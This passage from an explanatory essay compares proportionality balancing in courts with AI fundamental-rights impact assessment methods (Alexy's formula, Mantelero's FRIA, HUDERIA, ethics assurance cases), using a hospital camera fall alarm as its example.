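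#### Do the numbers only restate a judgment?

Every result in the table follows from grades that the court chose beforehand. Critics think the formula does nothing more than turn those grades into a result. Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), complains that judges who balance stop asking what is right or wrong and instead ask whether something is adequate, intensive or far-reaching. Timothy Endicott, in *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), warns that talk of weighing can make a choice between incommensurable interests look like a measurement. But he does not conclude that courts must refuse such choices, since somebody has to resolve the dispute.

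Alexy had already answered a similar charge from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who called balancing irrational and a danger to rights. *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* replies that the grades are claims for which judges can give reasons, and that in some cases hardly anyone would dispute them. For example, a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets interferes only lightly with the business of selling tobacco, while the health risks are serious. A total ban on tobacco would interfere seriously.

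In a harder case, the German satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded the officer 12,000 marks, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. It read the first phrase as satire that injured the officer moderately at most, so damages for it were disproportionate. It found the second seriously humiliating, so that part of the award could stand. A critic can dispute the court's reading of the first phrase without rejecting the whole judgment.

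This is a good defence of writing the grades down, but a weaker one of the numbers. With one principle on each side, equal abstract weights and equally reliable evidence, only the order of the grades matters. Replacing 1, 2 and 4 with 1, 2 and 3 would change no outcome. The distances matter once a court adds another interest, as Alexy's extended formula allows. Suppose giving up the cameras would be a moderate loss for safety and a light one for equal treatment. Privacy then prevails with

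4 / (2 + 1) = 1.33,

but with 3 as the top grade the result is 3 / (2 + 1) = 1, a stalemate. Alexy's reason for doubling the numbers is that a right resists interference more strongly as the interference grows. That is plausible, but it is itself a judgment about values, as the points in HEAVENS were.

A court could avoid the problem by leaving out the third step. *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* examines such reduced tests, along with categorical rules about what a right covers. The drawback of a reduced test is that the court would have to allow the hospital's cameras if no equally effective alternative existed, no matter how much they intruded or how few falls they detected.

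### Safety against privacy in court

Real cases often turn on the evidence for the safety benefit. The three courts described here also disposed of the question at different points.

#### Searching for terrorists in Germany

Gorzoni's *Structuring balancing within rational standards?* uses a data-screening case to study how rational balancing can be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, German police searched for terrorist "sleepers" by comparing records from universities, registration offices and the central register of foreigners. In North Rhine-Westphalia alone, the police collected data on about five million people. A Moroccan student complained, and the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case in 2006.

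The court accepted that screening was suitable and necessary, so the case depended on balancing its aim against the intrusion. Preventing a terrorist attack is about as important as an aim can be. But the search affected a very large number of people who had given no cause for suspicion, and could expose some of them to further investigation. The court ruled that police may screen data in this way only if there is a concrete danger to something as important as life or the security of the state, and that the general threat since September 2001 was not enough.

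The judges therefore set a threshold for the evidence, without deciding how many searched records each prevented attack would justify. A severity grade alone would have justified the search, because a terrorist attack would get the top grade on almost any scale.

#### Body scanners at American airports

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2011), a US federal appeals court considered scanners that produced images of passengers' bodies through their clothes. American courts do not usually use the three-step test, but this court also weighed the intrusion against the public interest, and found that safety outweighed privacy. The scanners could reveal liquid or powder explosives, which metal detectors miss. The agency distorted the images and deleted them once it had cleared the passenger, and passengers could choose a pat-down instead. However, the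 court criticised the agency for introducing the scanners without first inviting public comment.

New software soon changed the choice by marking suspicious objects on a generic outline, so no officer needs to look at an image of the passenger's body. Congress made such software compulsory in 2012, and in 2013 the agency removed the scanners of a manufacturer that could not supply it in time. A hospital that successfully argues for cameras should therefore expect to have to justify them again when a less intrusive alarm comes onto the market.

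#### Cameras in Montenegrin lecture halls

In 2011 a university dean in Montenegro had cameras installed in lecture halls to protect people and property and to monitor teaching. Two professors objected. The national data protection agency found no evidence of danger in the halls and ordered the university to remove the cameras, but the country's courts refused to award the professors compensation.

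In *Antović and Mirković v. Montenegro* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the applicants. It held that the university's filming of them had interfered with their private lives without a proper basis in national law, so it did not have to weigh safety against privacy. The university had named a safety aim without showing that there was a safety problem. An assessor using a severity scale could have given the feared harm a high grade without noticing this.

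### Choosing a risk tier by proportionality

The same test could determine which legal duties should apply to an AI system. In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues object that the May 2023 draft of the EU AI Act bases its risk tiers on broad fields of use. They would assign a tier to each *risk scenario*, so that one system could be high-risk in one setting and limited-risk in another.

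In the assessment, an authority first describes the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability and the existing safeguards. This part of the method comes from research on climate risk. The authority then uses a simplified version of Alexy's formula to check whether a tier is proportionate. The formula divides the tier's interference with the system's benefits, such as preventing falls, by the importance of protecting what the system endangers, such as privacy. Each is multiplied by an abstract weight.

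Novelli and colleagues suggest that the result should lie between 1 and 4. A lower result means the tier's measures are too soft, and a higher one means they are too strict. Their numbers give the following results with equal abstract weights, with acceptable ones in bold.

| Importance of protecting privacy | Minimal risk (1) | Limited risk (2) | High risk (4) | Ban (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | **1** | **2** | **4** | 16 |
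| Moderate (2) | 0.5 | **1** | **2** | 8 |
| Severe (4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | **1** | **4** |
| Major (16) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | **1** |

If the authority considers the threat to privacy severe, it could justify either regulating the camera alarm as high-risk or banning it. These outcomes differ greatly for the hospital and the manufacturer. Only a "major" threat leads to a single tier. The formula rules out clear mismatches but leaves most of the choice to the authority.

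The importance scale also has no values between 4 and 16, but both of the paper's worked examples use 8. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fix binding numbers for fundamental rights in advance. They use numbers for clarity and would also accept non-numerical comparisons.

Novelli and colleagues propose dividing the work between institutions: the EU legislator would set the abstract weights and the main risk factors, national authorities would assess particular cases, and the Court of Justice would protect the core of each right. This would give national authorities more discretion than the AI Act's fixed lists do, which the final Act kept. Novelli and colleagues concede that it might complicate the procedure.

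### Rating each right by itself

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, rejects a single index for all rights. His three-phase method, set out in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), gives each right its own risk index and leaves any balancing between rights until afterwards. He designed it for assessments such as those Article 27 of the AI Act requires, and led a project of the Catalan data protection authority that turned it into a template.

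1. They describe the system, where and how people will use it, who could be affected and which rights are at stake.
2. They rate the impact on each of those rights. Probability and the share of people exposed give the likelihood, while the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it give the severity. Likelihood and severity together give that right's index.
3. They choose measures to prevent or reduce the harm, rate each right again and monitor the system in use.

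In the Catalan guide *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) explain why different rights need separate impact indices. A small effect on one right does not compensate for a large effect on another, so a low impact on data protection and a high impact on freedom of expression do not add up to a medium impact overall.

For the camera alarm, assessors might rate the impact on privacy very high and the impact on equal treatment low. If blurring the images reduced the privacy rating to medium, the record would show which right the blurring had protected and by how much.

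Assessors who have rated every right separately still have to weigh whether the remaining intrusion is justified. In an example from Mantelero and colleagues, the same video surveillance may be proportionate in a high-crime area and inappropriate where no such public interest exists. The method also combines ordinal grades within each right, so the usual problems with risk matrices still apply at that level.

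Separate scores for each right can also be numerical. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* describes FRIAct, a tool that combines a questionnaire with a matrix. For each right in the EU Charter, the tool calculates the significance of the impact from the impact's severity and probability.

The Catalan project tested its template on four cases, in education, staff management, healthcare and welfare services. One, described in the Catalan Data Protection Authority's *Model RIA*, was a voice assistant for elderly people. According to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025), people with the right background could complete the first round of assessment, mitigation and reassessment with limited effort. This account comes from Mantelero's own university and gives no figure for the hours spent. It supports the claim that the method is workable,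 but doesn't show whether a second team would have given the same ratings.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) lists the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities among the bodies that have adopted the model. It also recommends a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management, but a small clinic might have to hire most of that team.

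### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has published a broader, voluntary method called HUDERIA. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has four elements.

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team identifies possible impacts and decides how much further work they call for. It also answers "zero questions" about whether to build or use the system at all.
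2. **Stakeholder engagement.** Where appropriate, the team consults people whom the system could affect, including those with little influence over its design.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each impact, the team considers its seriousness, its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its reversibility and its probability, with attention to the most vulnerable groups.
4. **Mitigation plan.** Avoiding harm comes first, followed by reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation and, as a last resort, compensating them.

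The team repeats the process when the system or its surroundings change. The resulting record lists each area of concern with its impacts, their assessment and the planned response.

One of the zero questions is whether existing technologies or procedures would solve the problem better. This question resembles the necessity step, and it is asked before a hospital has spent money on cameras. Because assessors using this method look at each group, they would also have to consider how badly the ward robot serves very small patients.

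Unlike Mantelero, the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method allows an overall score. Authorities or project teams can choose numerical formulas, matrices or qualitative rules, so two hospitals could both follow HUDERIA and combine the same ratings differently. Teams also weigh unlike values against each other at the start, when they consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks. But they can reject a system as incompatible with human rights without finishing that comparison, so rights can still act as limits.

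Ukraine tried the method in 2024 and 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk report in *From Treaty to Practice* that the products included video analytics software, a fitness app and a tool that fills in doctors' reports. Each company had a mentor with legal expertise. The participants asked for basic training in human rights and for more examples of how severe a harm would be for different groups.

Even with separate ratings, assessors need to know what counts as a serious leak. Leslie and Klymchuk, who were involved in the work, describe the feedback as constructive. They do not report how closely teams agreed or compare the products with others developed without the method. In August 2025, Ukraine's digital ministry added HUDERIA to the expert support in its AI sandbox, a programme for testing new systems.

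### An ethics argument for every affected group

Safety engineers use assurance cases to argue that a system is safe enough. Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues extend the idea to ethics in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (2023). Developers who follow their pattern argue that using a particular system in a particular setting is ethically acceptable.

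1. They show what benefits the system brings, and to whom.
2. They show that they have reduced the risk of harm and that the remaining risk is tolerable.
3. They show that the system does not unduly restrict people's control over their own lives.
4. They argue that the distribution of these benefits, risks and constraints among the affected groups is fair.

Each claim needs evidence. For the camera alarm, the fourth step could start from a list like this.

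| Group | Benefit | Possible harm | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to fall | Faster help | Strangers could see footage of them undressing | They cannot be unobserved in their rooms |
| Patients unlikely to fall | Very little | The same | The same |
| Nurses | Fewer rounds at night | Managers could use the footage against them | Less freedom in how they work |
| Visitors | None | Footage of private conversations could leak | They cannot visit unobserved |

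The second row shows that patients who hardly ever fall give up as much privacy as the others but gain almost no safety. A comparison of "safety" with "privacy" misses this problem. The hospital could switch on the cameras only for patients who have a high risk of falling and agree to be filmed. This would keep most of the safety benefit and film far fewer people. The hospital would still need a rule for patients who are too confused to agree.

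The pattern has no formula for the last step, so developers have to justify the distribution themselves. That is appropriate for a moral judgment, but it lets a developer pick a conclusion first and then argue for it. The main example from Porter, Habli and colleagues is a hypothetical driverless taxi service, which shows how to justify a distribution but not how often reviewers would accept a bad justification.

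### Which procedure suits which decision

The procedures start from different information and give the final word to different people.

| Procedure | Main input | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality test | A disputed measure, its aim and its alternatives | A court, or an authority whose decision a court can review | Reasoned decision |
| Scenario-based tiers | A risk scenario and the weights of the values | National authority, within EU rules | Tier and calculation |
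| Mantelero's method | Impacts on each right | The organisation, advised by experts | One index for each right, before and after mitigation |
| HUDERIA | Impacts on people, democracy and the rule of law | The project team or an authority | List of impacts and mitigation plan |
| Ethics argument | Benefits, harms and constraints for each group | Developers make the case, and a regulator may review it | Claims linked to evidence |

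None of the sources on these procedures reports how often independent assessors agree. Courts can partly make up for this by consulting earlier judgments, which show what judges have treated as a serious interference, but the seven judges in the Montenegrin case still split four to three. A hospital panel assessing a new kind of alarm without precedents should not expect closer agreement.

A full legal challenge is far too slow for routine decisions. The lecture-hall cameras went up in 2011, and the final ruling came more than six years later. An internal assessment is quicker, but it can become a formality. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer organisation, praises a Dutch questionnaire for encouraging reflection but warns that users need guidance to avoid superficial answers. Sorting systems early, as HUDERIA does, saves work where the impacts are minor.

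Outsiders can read a court's reasoning and challenge it, but internal assessments may never leave the organisation that wrote them. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) criticises the assessments under the AI Act as self-assessments with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed template. According to CECU, a competing draft led by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law would make assessors justify every risk level and every choice of countermeasure in writing. Those written reasons would help a patient's lawyer more than a more precise score would.

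Courts may hear from only some of the people a decision would harm. A patient who objects to the cameras can speak in court, but nobody may speak for the five people a year whose falls would go unnoticed without cameras, because they cannot be identified in advance. An ethics argument or a HUDERIA assessment can record the interests of both groups before the hospital decides. If the hospital then chooses the floor sensors, it could spend some of the money saved on cameras on extra night rounds for the patients most likely to fall.
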